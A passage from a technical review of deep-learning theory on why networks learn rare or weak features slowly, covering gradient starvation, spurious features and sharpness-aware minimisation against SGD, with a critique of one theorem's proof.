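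Under the cubic function, frequency has little effect on which feature is learned first. A fast feature in 96% of the examples has to be only 1.4% stronger than the slow feature, and one in an eighth of them has to be twice as strong. How much extra strength makes up for lower frequency depends on the network. To be learned as quickly, a feature in a quarter as many examples needs 1.6 times the strength under the cubic function and twice the strength in the ReLU patch model. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) analyses a ReLU network that trains both of its layers on classes that each consist of one repeated vector. In that network, the speed of learning is proportional to frequency times input length, so a class with a quarter of the frequency needs inputs four times as long.

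Nguyen and colleagues' theorem covers only early training, when the examples without the fast feature still have a high loss. Training then goes on to fit those examples. Nguyen and colleagues remark, but don't prove, that networks often overfit the slow feature later in training, so that what they learn doesn't carry over to new examples. The patch argument suggests how this could happen. Once the network classifies the yellow tigers confidently by their coats, their g_i are close to zero and their stripes hardly affect the gradient. The network then learns about stripes almost only from the white tigers, so stripes are in effect a rare feature even though every tiger has them.

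### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues gave this effect the name gradient starvation: by lowering the loss, one feature removes the gradient from which the network would have learned another. In their theorem, every example of a class has a feature x₁, a fraction π of them also has a feature x₂, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Let α and β measure how far the network has learned x₁ and x₂, both scaled to length one, and let z be the weight of the second layer. Then

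rate of change of α = πz·g(α+β) + (1−π)z·g(α)

rate of change of β = πz·g(α+β)

where g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(zu)) is the pull of an example on which the network's response is u. An example with both features has less pull than one with x₁ alone, so β grows at most π times as fast as α. When training stops, the network has some log-odds L in favour of the class when it sees x₁ alone, and at most about πL when it sees x₂ alone. Stopping at 99.99% confidence makes L about 9.2. If x₂ appears in 10% of the class, the network's confidence in an example with only x₂ is at most 72%, and if it appears in 4%, at most 59%.

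The factor π in this bound reflects the frequency effect and would be there even if every example kept the same pull. Starvation comes from the difference between g(α) and g(α+β), which pushes the true confidence below the bound. A confidence of 59% is above one half, so the network would still label a noiseless example correctly. It gets the label wrong only if some disturbance, such as the memorised noise in the patch model, overcomes the weak response.

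Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained an ordinary deep network on the result. It reached 100% accuracy on training and test images with the altered brightness, but 43.2% on the untouched test images, which is worse than guessing. The network had not used the animals' shapes, although every picture contained them. This is good evidence that an easy feature can prevent a network from learning a harder one, but it doesn't show the effect of rarity, since the brightness cue was in every training image.

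*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines starvation for very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in the weights. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. With weight decay and cross-entropy loss (the kind used throughout the patch model), the stronger of two features starves the weaker whenever the training examples couple them. The proof covers two features and assumes the coupling is small.

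In the paper's illustration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units has to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lay very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser (Adam) did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising the size of the network's outputs did. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the penalty stops the network from becoming so confident on one feature that the other gets no gradient.

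Gradient starvation can also help when new examples have the same dominant feature as the training set, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from overfitting to them. For example, relying on the orange coat does not reduce accuracy on yellow tigers.

### When the common feature favours the wrong label

A waterbird on land has a background that counts against it. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculated how both parts of such an image affect the output of a two-layer network early in training. Each example has a core feature v_c, which determines the class, and a spurious feature v_s, which merely tends to accompany it. Up to a common factor that grows with time, their contributions are

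core: (n_c/n) × ‖v_c‖²

spurious: ((n_same − n_other)/n) × ‖v_s‖²

Here n_c is the size of the class, and n_same and n_other count the examples with this spurious feature inside and outside the class.

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, with 95 of each on their usual background, and the background signal is 1.5 times as long as the bird signal. In units of ‖v_c‖², the bird contributes 0.5 to the score and the background contributes about 1.0. A waterbird over water scores 1.5 in favour of the right class. A waterbird on land scores −0.5, so the network classifies it as a landbird, even though it has learned something about waterbirds.

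Slightly later in training, a feature's influence depends on how much it varies between examples relative to its length. Yang and colleagues prove that the core feature, here the bird, contributes at most about √2 times the ratio of the background's relative variability to the bird's. If the background's relative variability is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should be 1. The proof assumes squared-error loss and a minority whose share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

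*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows training further, on a task where the right rule is harder to learn. Each input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is minus the product of the first two entries (the exclusive-or rule, XOR), so neither entry alone gives any information about it. The third entry equals the label in all but a fraction π of the examples. SGD trains both layers of a ReLU network, with a fresh batch at each step.

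They prove that if π shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension grows, with high probability accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens within a number of steps that would be enough to learn the XOR rule if the third entry carried no information.

At the start, all examples have the same influence on the gradient. The third entry correlates directly with the label, so each neuron's weight on it grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR pair also grow, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network's output soon just follows the third entry, which gives majority examples a margin of about M and minority examples about −M. As M rises, the majority's influence falls like exp(−M), and the growth of the XOR weights slows with it. Each minority example still has a strong influence, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

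The result depends on how small the minority is. If π stays constant, the weight on the third entry stops growing at a margin of about log((1−π)/π), where the minority's pull balances the majority's. In a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weights then grow at the rate

2π(1−π) × log((1−π)/π)

This is about 0.40 for a minority of 10%, 0.24 for 4% and 0.09 for 1%, in the same units of training time. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons specialised in the XOR pair, while others kept the third entry. So a wrong-way feature delays learning of the right one, and the delay becomes prohibitive only when the minority is very small. There is still no full proof for constant π.

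The failure in the theorem also differs from the one in Waterbirds. With fresh batches, the network can't memorise anything, so it misclassifies the minority in training too. A network trained repeatedly on the same images eventually fits its minority examples, as the Waterbirds network did. If it has barely learned the right rule by then, it has to fit them largely by memorising their noise.

### How much longer the minority takes

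In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) studied the extra training needed to fit a minority. They split the training loss into majority and minority parts. If the minority part has small enough gradients and curvature, every minimum of the whole loss lies close to a minimum of the majority part. In a two-class task made from CIFAR-10, with a minority of about 3%, they trained a network first on the majority and then on all the data. The second stage moved the weight vector by only 0.6% of its length but took an average of 469 passes through the data.

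Their lower bound on the extra time is for linear regression, along a path that reaches the majority-only solution before turning towards the full one. The distance to the full solution can't shrink faster than exp(−Λt), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. Closing all but a share ε of the gap therefore takes at least

extra time ≥ (1/Λ) × log(1/ε)

Closing 99% of the gap takes a time of at least 4.6/Λ. This bound doesn't include the minority's size, and the gap closes more slowly along directions with smaller eigenvalues, so the actual delay can be much longer.

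Bachoc and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 images to 50 and measured how long networks took to reach 90% training accuracy. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million weights, took nearly four times as long on the rare class as on the data overall. With 500 images it took about 2.6 times as long, and with 4,000 there was no delay. Larger networks had shorter delays. With 50 images, ResNet-101 took about two and a half times as long on the rare class.

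Frequency alone doesn't predict the delay. High-income women made up about 3% of a census dataset and took five times as long to learn as the data overall, while bluish images, also about 3% of a set of satellite photographs, took 1.45 times as long. The two tasks used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but a difference this large fits the idea that the strength of the minority's signal matters too.

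These figures are all training accuracies. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks for a minority, which makes sense if the network hasn't yet fitted the minority's training examples. Below the threshold in the patch model, though, longer training would raise the minority's training accuracy but not its test accuracy.

### Adding minority examples

In the patch model, adding images of white tigers reduces the error on white tigers but increases the error on yellow ones. Adding 92 rare images to the worked example gives 96 of each kind. Both signals then have a ratio of about 1.56, which means an error of about 6%. The rare signal's error falls from 46%, but the common signal's rises from 1.5% because the filters now hold the noise of 192 images instead of 100.

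Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, found that raising the minority fraction can worsen generalization on the minority itself. In their model, each group is a Gaussian cloud of inputs with its own mean and covariance, and a fixed network with one hidden layer generates the labels for all groups. A second network of the same shape learns from these examples, starting near the first network's weights. If the groups' means have equal length, raising the share of the group with the smallest covariance improves the error bounds, both for that group and on average. Raising the share of the group with the largest covariance worsens both. Widely scattered inputs push the sigmoid activation to its flat ends, where the gradient is small, so the network learns less from each one.

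Li and colleagues simulated two groups, one with ten times the variance of the other. Test loss on the minority fell as its share grew from 0 to 50% when it was the lower-variance group, but rose as its share grew from 0 to 30% when it was the higher-variance group. They then trained networks to recognise blond hair on 5,000 CelebA faces and varied the proportions of men and women. Increasing the minority's share had opposite effects depending on which sex was the minority. The men's images had the larger covariance in the network's feature space, as the theory requires, but the difference was only 4% (5.18 against 4.97), which is weak support for the theory's explanation of the opposite trends.

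The quality of the added examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues added 300 noisy copies to 1,000 male faces, accuracy on men first rose and then fell as they increased the noise.

Their theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the error itself rises. It also uses the same labelling rule for every group, so a network can learn about the minority from majority examples. The network may do better with more majority examples if those are more informative. Yellow tigers can't replace white ones in this way when the signal is the white coat, because only white tigers have one.

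## What sharpness-aware minimisation changes in the patch model

In the patch model, SGD fails on a weak signal because each filter memorises noise while it is still learning the signal. Chen and colleagues prove that with a period of SAM at the start of training, the network learns the signal first and memorises the noise later. Their theorem covers data with a single signal. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) applies the theorem to typical and atypical subclasses and concludes that SAM can succeed on atypical examples where SGD fails. The proof in *SAMOSA* has a gap, but narrower conditions on the two signal strengths would probably close it.

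### How the uphill move blocks noise

Under SGD, a filter learns an example's noise only if that noise activates it. SAM changes one thing in the update rules for γ and ρ_i: a patch now has to activate the moved copy of the filter, w̃, instead of the filter itself. (Chen and colleagues keep g_i, the pull of an example, at its value for the original weights. SAM would compute it at the copy as well, but early in training g_i is near ½ and it can never exceed 1, so this simplification should matter little.)

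Take a positive filter that responds to the noise ξ_k of a training image labelled +1. The response pushes the output towards the recorded label, which lowers the loss, so the uphill move pushes the filter away from ξ_k. How far can be estimated for the start of training, when every g_i is near ½, each filter responds to about half of the noise vectors, and noise makes up most of the gradient. The move then lowers the filter's response to ξ_k by about

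τσ_p√d / √(Bm)

With a million dimensions, σ_p = 1, m = 100 filters of each sign, batches of B = 100 and τ = 0.05, the drop is 0.5. A filter's response of 0.3 therefore becomes −0.2 after the move. ReLU's slope is zero there, so the gradient at the copy has no ξ_k term, and ρ_k doesn't change when SAM applies that gradient to the original filter.

Chen and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.3 that early in training, with a suitable τ, this happens whenever a filter responds to the noise of a batch example whose recorded label matches the filter's sign, whether or not that label is correct.

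The lemma doesn't stop a filter from learning noise if the filter doesn't respond to ξ_k, because the uphill move might switch it on, and ρ_k would then rise by one small step. But such a filter can't have learned much of ξ_k, so ρ_k is still small after the step, and the lemma applies once the filter responds. Chen and colleagues conclude that every ρ_i stays below 1/12 throughout the SAM phase. Their corresponding bound for SGD grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

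### Why the signal survives

The same uphill move also pushes filters away from the signal, but by much less. Half of the batch may share the signal patch μ, while only one example has the noise ξ_k. Against that, the noise vector is far longer. The drop in the response to μ, as a fraction of the drop in the response to ξ_k, is about

B‖μ‖² / (2(P−1)σ_p²d)

For two patches, batches of 100, a million dimensions and a signal of length 10, this is 0.005, so the move that lowers the noise response by 0.5 lowers the signal response by only 0.0025.

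Even a larger drop wouldn't stop the filter from learning the signal, because correctly labelled examples of both classes push γ up. If the move turns a positive filter's response to μ negative, the copy responds to −μ instead and learns from the other class. A filter can't learn noise this way, because the training set contains ξ_k but not −ξ_k.

So γ grows during the SAM phase about as it would under SGD. Chen and colleagues set the length of the phase at

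mB / (12ηn‖μ‖²)

passes through the data, which is short enough to keep γ below 1/12 and long enough for it to reach some positive constant that doesn't depend on the dimension.

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) found a case in which the blocking fails. They study networks that have to forget some of their training examples, including a method that lowers the loss on the examples to keep and raises it on the examples to forget. In the same patch model, they prove that SAM still switches off filters that respond to the noise of a kept example, but leaves them on for a forgotten one. Because training aims to raise a forgotten example's loss, SAM's uphill step on the overall objective lowers that loss, which strengthens the filter's response to the example's noise. SAM then memorises the forgotten examples' noise about as much as SGD does. Its resistance to noise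 therefore depends on whether training aims to lower or raise each example's loss, which an explanation based only on flat minima would not account for.

### The theorem for SAM

Theorem 4.1 combines the SAM phase with ordinary training. It sets the perturbation radius at

τ = constant × m√B / (Pσ_p√d)

and trains in two phases, with constants and logarithmic factors left out here:

1. SAM for mB/(ηεn‖μ‖²) steps;
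2. SGD for mn/(ηεdP²σ_p²) steps.

With high probability, the network reaches a training loss of at most ε and a test error of at most p + ε. The signal only has to satisfy

‖μ‖ ≥ Pσ_p × a logarithmic factor

SGD needs a signal longer than this by a factor of about (d/n)^(1/4). With 100 training examples, that factor is 10 in a million dimensions and 100 in ten billion. SAM's requirement hardly changes as the dimension grows, because it depends on the dimension only logarithmically. SAM still needs some minimum signal strength because the noise vectors that the filters learn overlap slightly with μ by chance, and these overlaps would mask a very short signal.

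The SGD phase is needed to fit the training set, because at the end of the SAM phase every example's margin is still between −0.5 and 0.5. Each example's loss is therefore at least 0.47, not far below the 0.69 of a network that outputs zero. SGD then fits the examples mostly by memorising their noise, as it does in ordinary training, but by then the network's filters already contain the signal.

In the earlier case of 100 examples in a million dimensions, the signal has length 5, half of what SGD needs. When SGD has raised a typical noise coefficient to 5, γ is 0.0125, the disturbance is about 0.05, and the network gets about 40% of new examples wrong. If a SAM phase first raises γ to 1/12, the most that the proof allows, then after the same amount of SGD γ is about 0.096, nearly twice the disturbance, and the error is about 3%.

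This calculation leaves out the disturbance from the random starting weights. It also uses the best case for γ, 1/12, although the proof guarantees only a far smaller constant. The dependence on dimension is more reliable than the percentages. Higher dimension makes SGD worse and SAM better. At a hundred million dimensions, SGD's signal would fall to a fortieth of the disturbance, while the γ learned under SAM would stay at 1/12 and the disturbance would fall to 0.005.

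To apply the theorem, a developer would have to know the noise level to set the radius τ and the signal strength to decide when to stop using SAM. The radius may also be larger than necessary, because it is proportional to m, whereas the estimate of the drop in noise response only requires it to be proportional to √m. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the gradient's length that shrinks as m grows, but then use a looser bound that doesn't.

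### SAM in simulation and on photographs

Chen and colleagues repeated their simulation with SAM at τ = 0.03 in place of gradient descent. SAM reached a low test error over a larger range of signal strengths and dimensions than gradient descent did, even when gradient descent used the higher learning rates that suited it better. The result was the same with batches of 10.

The simulation supports the theorem's conclusion better than it supports the proposed mechanism. Chen and colleagues do not describe switching from SAM to gradient descent, and they used one τ for every dimension, whereas the theorem's τ shrinks as the dimension grows. Their τ also looks too small to switch off most filters at the start. If each filter covers a whole patch, the default starting weights in PyTorch (the software they used) give a typical noise response of about 0.6. By the estimate above, the uphill move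 lowers this response by at most 0.07 at 1,000 dimensions, which would switch off about 9% of the responding filters, and by at most 0.3 at 20,000, which would switch off about 40%. SAM still did better in the simulation, which suggests that either partial blocking is enough or something else also helped.

On real photographs the gains were modest. Chen and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and trained a wide residual network with each method:

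| Variance of added noise | SGD accuracy | SAM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.69% | 97.19% |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% |
| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% |

SAM was more accurate than SGD at every noise level, and its lead grew from half a point to nearly a full point. But noise lowered SAM's accuracy almost as much as SGD's, by about 17 points in each case. In the patch model, SAM should keep working well over a range of noise levels at which SGD fails, and no such range appeared in these results.

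Chen and colleagues also tested whether SAM matters most early in training. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, switching from SGD to SAM at different points. SGD alone gave 76.4% accuracy. With τ = 0.02, accuracy was 77.1% when the switch came after a tenth of training and 76.6% when it came after nine tenths. The early switch helped more, as the theory predicts. With τ = 0.01, however, the early switch raised accuracy by 0.5 points and the late one still raised it by 0.3, although the network would have memorised much of its noise by then. With τ = 0.05, SAM gave no improvement at any starting point.

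These runs switch from SGD to SAM, the reverse of the theorem's order, so they don't test whether a short SAM phase at the start is enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) also examines a late switch to SAM. Any benefit from switching late must come from something other than stopping the network from learning noise early in training.

### A theorem about typical and atypical examples

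Kim and colleagues proposed choosing which images to label by finding those on which networks trained with SAM and SGD disagree most. To justify this, they needed SAM and SGD to differ on atypical images but not on typical ones.

Their data model gives both subclasses the same signal direction. A typical example has the signal patch yaμ and an atypical one has ybμ, where y is the label, a is larger than b, and no labels are flipped. This describes the tiger in mist better than the white tiger. Rarity doesn't appear in the theorem. Kim and colleagues apply the model to the last two layers of a deep network. They assume that the earlier layers have already given rarer subclasses a weaker signal.

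Theorem A.6 asserts that some a and b exist for which:

- SGD has a test error of at most ε on typical examples and at least 10% on atypical ones;
- SAM followed by SGD has a test error of at most ε on both.

To prove it, Kim and colleagues choose a so that a‖μ‖ lies above the SGD threshold, and b so that b‖μ‖ lies below that threshold but above the minimum SAM requires. They then apply Chen and colleagues' theorems with signal aμ to get the results for typical examples, and with signal bμ to get those for atypical ones.

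### Where the proof breaks down

Chen and colleagues' theorems apply to networks whose training and test examples have the same signal strength, so the second application is valid for a network trained on atypical examples. In Kim and colleagues' definition, however, all the training examples are typical, and atypical examples appear only in the test. The network has therefore learned the direction μ from the stronger signal.

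The scaling argument shows how much this matters. Measure signal strength in units of the SGD threshold, so that a signal of strength 1 is just strong enough, and set ‖μ‖ to 1. After training on typical examples, the filter's response to aμ is a² times the disturbance from memorised noise. Its response to bμ is smaller by a factor of b/a, so for an atypical example

signal / disturbance ≈ (b/a) × a² = ab

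SGD's error on atypical examples thus depends on the product ab and not on b alone. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the atypical signal is below the threshold, and the proof gives an error of at least 10%. The scaling argument gives a signal five times the disturbance:

| Strength in training | Strength in the test | Signal / disturbance | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | practically zero |
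| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% |

The proof uses the last row at a step that requires the middle one. In the tiger example, a network that has learned the coat thoroughly from clear photographs can recognise it in mist, even though it couldn't have learned it from misty photographs alone.

Unknown constants can't rescue the argument. However small b is, a large enough a makes the product ab large, provided that the dimension is high enough for the theorem to allow that a. Chen and colleagues' own lemmas support this. Their Lemma C.16 fixes the ratio of signal learning to noise learning up to constants. Following their test-error proof with the signal response multiplied by b/a gives

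SGD's atypical error ≤ exp(−(ab)²/C)

for some constant C, once ab is large enough. So for many of the pairs a and b that Kim and colleagues' proof permits, SGD succeeds on both subclasses.

The step for SAM has the same flaw. The network again learns only from typical examples, and its response to an atypical one is b/a times its response to a typical one. Requiring b‖μ‖ to exceed SAM's minimum doesn't by itself guarantee that this smaller response outweighs the disturbance.

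### Repairing the subclass theorem

The theorem could still be true even though one proof fails, because it holds as long as some suitable a and b exist, and other choices seem to work.

SGD succeeds on typical examples only if a is comfortably above 1. For it to also fail on atypical ones, ab must be small, so b must be below about 1/a. If the disturbance is Gaussian, an error of 10% corresponds to ab ≈ 1.3.

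SAM has to succeed on atypical examples. After the SAM phase, the response to a typical signal is a constant, and the response to an atypical signal is b/a times that constant. The later memorisation of noise adds a disturbance of order √(n/d), up to a logarithmic factor. The signal wins if b/a is well above √(n/d). Together the two requirements are

a√(n/d) ≪ b < 1/a

where ≪ means "much smaller than". Such a b exists if a is well below (d/n)^(1/4), which grows without limit as d/n does. Chen and colleagues already assume almost the same thing. Their condition on the dimension, applied to the typical signal, keeps a below (d/n)^(1/4) up to a logarithmic factor.

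The random starting weights add a further limit. Theorem 4.1 uses starting weights so large that their disturbance on a new image is of constant order, apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't shrink as d/n grows. The response to a typical signal can outweigh this disturbance, but the response to an atypical signal, which is b/a times as large, might not. Chen and colleagues' proof seems to work with smaller starting weights, down to a scale of about 1/(a‖μ‖√d) in the original units. Below that scale, too few filters would still respond to each image's noise when SGD takes over for SGD to fit the training set. At that scale, the atypical signal outweighs the starting weights if b‖μ‖ is well above Pσ_p. This is SAM's usual minimum, which Kim and colleagues had already imposed on b. In threshold units, b must be well above (n/d)^(1/4).

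A numerical example satisfies all the conditions. Take 100 training examples and ten billion dimensions, so that √(n/d) is 0.0001 and (n/d)^(1/4) is 0.01. Let a = 2 and b = 0.3:

- SGD's signal is 4 times the disturbance on typical examples, an error of about 0.003%.
- It is 0.6 times the disturbance on atypical examples, an error of about 27%.
- For SAM, b/a is 0.15, which is 1,500 times √(n/d), and b is 30 times its minimum.

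At a million dimensions, b/a would be only 15 times √(n/d), and b only 3 times its minimum. The scaling argument omits constants and logarithmic factors that could easily cancel these margins.

This makes the existence claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Proving that SGD fails would require redoing the argument in which a short vector v shifts the noise. That argument should carry over with a shorter v, because the noise has to outweigh only b/a times as much signal as before. A proof for SAM would have to follow the atypical response through both phases of training and deal with the starting weights, because the two theorems assume different scales. The scale in Theorem 4.1 is about √(d/n) times the upper limit for SGD, even though the theorem's own conditions include that limit. Larger starting weights add disturbance on new images, so they don't explain SAM's lower test error. But as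 the theorems stand, Kim and colleagues' result compares SGD and SAM runs that start from differently scaled weights.

The repaired version also predicts that SAM should help most when SGD can only just classify the typical images. SAM's advantage over SGD on atypical examples is proportional to √(d/n)/a², so it shrinks as the typical signal gets stronger. If SGD learns the shared direction well from typical images, it can also recognise the fainter version in atypical ones, which leaves little for SAM to improve.

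### Signals with their own direction

Neither theorem covers the case where a white tiger's coat is a separate signal v, which SAM has to learn from the small fraction π of training images that contain it.

The scaling argument suggests that SAM may help with the rare subclass. SAM's uphill move blocks noise because noise vectors are long, but v is short, so the filters can keep learning it. If μ and v are equally strong, γ_v grows π times as fast as γ_μ, so when the SAM phase ends with γ_μ at a constant, γ_v is π times that constant. SGD then adds a disturbance of order √(n/d), so SAM should succeed on the rare subclass if π is well above √(n/d). SGD alone requires the rare signal to be 1/√π times as strong as its usual threshold, a condition that is much harder to meet when d/n is large.

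In the earlier worked example, with 100 images, 25,600 dimensions and four rare images, √(n/d) is about 0.06 and π is 0.04. SAM would fail there too, at least if it stopped as early as the theorem requires. With ten billion dimensions, √(n/d) would be 0.0001, which would give SAM a good margin.

A longer SAM phase might help. Once the network classifies the yellow tigers confidently, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, but the uphill move still has length τ, so nearly all of that move pushes the filters away from the white tigers' noise. If only four images in a batch of 100 still contribute much to the gradient, the estimate for the drop in noise response has √4 in place of √100, making the drop five times as large. SAM would then block the white tigers' noise more strongly just when SGD starts to memorise it. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it relies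 on every g_i staying between 0.3 and 0.7.

Having very few images in a subclass causes a separate problem. Chen and colleagues show that γ rises despite flipped labels and random batches by counting the batches in which correctly labelled examples of each class make up between a quarter and three quarters of the total. A subclass with four images can never reach a quarter of a batch of 100, and most small batches contain none of its images. The subclass also lacks the averaging that protects μ from wrong labels. If one of the four white tigers has the wrong label, it cancels a third of what the other three contribute.

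The closest existing theory for separate directions is in *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026), which studies a simpler network without ReLU. This two-layer diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate by one weight from each layer and adds up the results. Most of the paper's analysis of training uses a single training example μ, whose coordinates act as features of different strengths. Ordinary gradient descent eventually relies on the largest coordinate. SAM does too if its loss goes to zero, but it relies on smaller coordinates first and shifts to larger ones as training continues.

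The cause is SAM's division by the length of the gradient. Suppose both layers start with the same positive weights w_j. Moon and colleagues' equations then reduce to

growth rate of w_j = μ_j × (1 − τμ_j/(√2 N))

where N is the length of the vector with entries μ_jw_j, and the rates use a rescaled time that is the same for every coordinate. Without SAM the rate is simply μ_j, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. SAM subtracts a penalty proportional to μ_j², which matters most when the weights are small. For features of strength 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the weaker feature grows while the stronger one shrinks as long as N lies between about 0.7 and 1.4. The stronger feature grows faster only after N passes 2.1.

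Moon and colleagues suggest that this early preference could help explain why SAM captures atypical patterns better than gradient descent. In their single example, though, the minor feature is weak rather than rare, and it appears alongside the major one. The model also has no random noise to memorise. Their analysis gives a reason for SAM to learn a weaker feature earlier, but it includes no theorem about test error on a subclass, so it does not prove that the network would then classify new white tigers correctly.

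## Whether sharpness-aware minimisation balances strong and weak features

Chen and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to blocking noise. Springer and colleagues describe a second effect that doesn't depend on noise, in which SAM learns a hard feature better than SGD does when images also contain an easy one. If they are right, a network trained with SAM would learn more about a tiger's stripes than one trained with SGD, even when the orange coat is enough to classify nearly every training image, and could use the stripes to recognise a white tiger. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SAM strengthens simplicity bias.

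### How the uphill move shifts the learning

Springer and colleagues study a network whose output has two parts:

f(x) = v_easy Φ_easy(x) + v_hard Φ_hard(x)

Here Φ_easy and Φ_hard are what the earlier layers compute from each feature, and v_easy and v_hard are output weights. In one step of training, example i changes the weights of the earlier layers in proportion to

y_i × g_i × (v_easy ∇Φ_easy(x_i) + v_hard ∇Φ_hard(x_i))

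The factor g_i is the example's pull, as in the patch model. In the bracket, v_easy and v_hard act as step sizes for learning the two features.

To keep the analysis simple, they use a version of SAM whose uphill move changes only the two output weights. From the gradient of the loss, the moved weights are

ṽ_easy = v_easy − τA_easy / √(A_easy² + A_hard²)

ṽ_hard = v_hard − τA_hard / √(A_easy² + A_hard²)

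where A_easy is the average of g_i y_i Φ_easy(x_i) over the batch, and A_hard is the same average for the hard feature. A well-learned feature has a large A, so the move takes more from its weight.

Suppose both weights are 1, A_easy is four times A_hard, and τ is 0.5. The move lowers v_easy to 0.51 and v_hard to 0.88. Relative to the easy feature, the hard feature's step size is now 1.7 times what it was. The pulls change too. In the table, the coat is the easy feature and stripes are the hard one, and a negative number is evidence for the wrong label:

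| Training image | Coat | Stripes | Pull under SGD | Pull under SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow tiger, stripes read correctly | 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Yellow tiger, stripes misread | 3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| White tiger | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Under SGD, the network misreads the second tiger's stripes but already classifies the image correctly from its coat, so the image does little to correct the error. SAM reduces the coat's contribution, so the image regains much of its influence on training. This counteracts gradient starvation.

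SAM hardly changes the white tiger's own pull. In a training set with 96 tigers of the first kind and four white ones, SAM would triple the total pull but reduce the white tigers' share from 38% to 13%. The larger total helps the model learn stripes, which every tiger has, but does little to help it learn the white coat, which appears in only four images.

The calculation is harder when SAM moves all the layers. For a batch of one example and a loss close to the usual one, Springer and colleagues estimate that the move multiplies the example's pull by about exp(τ‖∇f‖), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In simple networks, this gradient has a larger norm for examples that produce large activations.

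### The line and the spiral

Springer and colleagues tested the idea on 300 training points with four coordinates each. The first two coordinates place a point on a straight line, with one class on each half. The other two place it on one of two spiral arms, one for each class. Either pair alone determines the label, but the spiral is much harder to learn. A three-layer network processed the two pairs separately, so the researchers could directly measure how well it had learned each feature.

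SGD and the simplified SAM both learned to predict the labels perfectly. SGD learned the line well and the spiral badly, while SAM learned both. The error on the spiral alone was highest for SGD and fell as τ increased, and this held for spirals of differing tightness.

SAM's uphill step lowered the line's output weight, as expected, but raised the spiral's. In the formula, a positive v_hard rises only when A_hard is negative, so the spiral part of the network must have favoured the wrong label, on balance, among the examples that still contributed to the gradient.

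Springer and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect on pulls from the effect on step sizes. They trained with ordinary SGD but used a fixed ratio of v_hard to v_easy, first only when computing the pulls, then only in the bracket with the feature gradients, then in both places. Each change alone reduced the error on the spiral by a similar amount, and both together matched the simplified SAM. This is good evidence that the two effects cause the improvement, at least in this small network.

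SAM still learned the spiral better than SGD when up to 10% of the features were flipped, when Gaussian noise was added, or when features were removed with a probability of up to 40%. Removing features brings the experiment closer to the case of white tigers, which lack the orange coat. SAM's advantage shrank when the batches were very large.

On CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues confirmed part of the mechanism with ordinary SAM. The uphill move evened out different images' influence on the training update, and gave more weight to images in which the network detected the hard feature poorly. They couldn't check the effect on step sizes, because a real network doesn't keep its features in separate parts and SAM perturbs every layer.

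### Feature quality in real images

Springer and colleagues measured how well a real network had learned a feature by freezing the network and training a linear probe, a new linear classifier that takes the network's last-layer activations as input. They trained and tested the probe on balanced data, in which the two features are uncorrelated. They called the feature with the lower probing error under SGD the easy one.

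Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used two datasets of paired images. In CIFAR-MNIST, each input joins a photograph of an aeroplane or a car to a handwritten 0 or 1, and the digit always matches the photograph. FMNIST-MNIST does the same with five kinds of clothing and five digits. The table gives probing errors in per cent, with the standard deviation over four runs:

| Dataset (easy feature, hard feature) | Easy, SGD | Easy, SAM | Hard, SGD | Hard, SAM |
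|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, sex) | 10.9 ± 1.15 | 8.7 ± 0.51 | 20.9 ± 0.93 | 15.1 ± 1.10 |
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 11.7 ± 2.28 | 7.8 ± 0.50 | 21.8 ± 0.99 | 19.7 ± 2.00 |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit, photograph) | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.03 | 12.7 ± 1.05 | 10.2 ± 0.51 |
| FMNIST-MNIST (digit, clothing) | 5.8 ± 4.15 | 0.3 ± 0.10 | 11.6 ± 1.93 | 10.5 ± 0.36 |

SAM had a lower error on the hard feature in every dataset. The improvements on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST are large compared with the variation between runs. The improvement is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and about equal to it on FMNIST-MNIST, so with four runs each, these two improvements could be partly due to chance.

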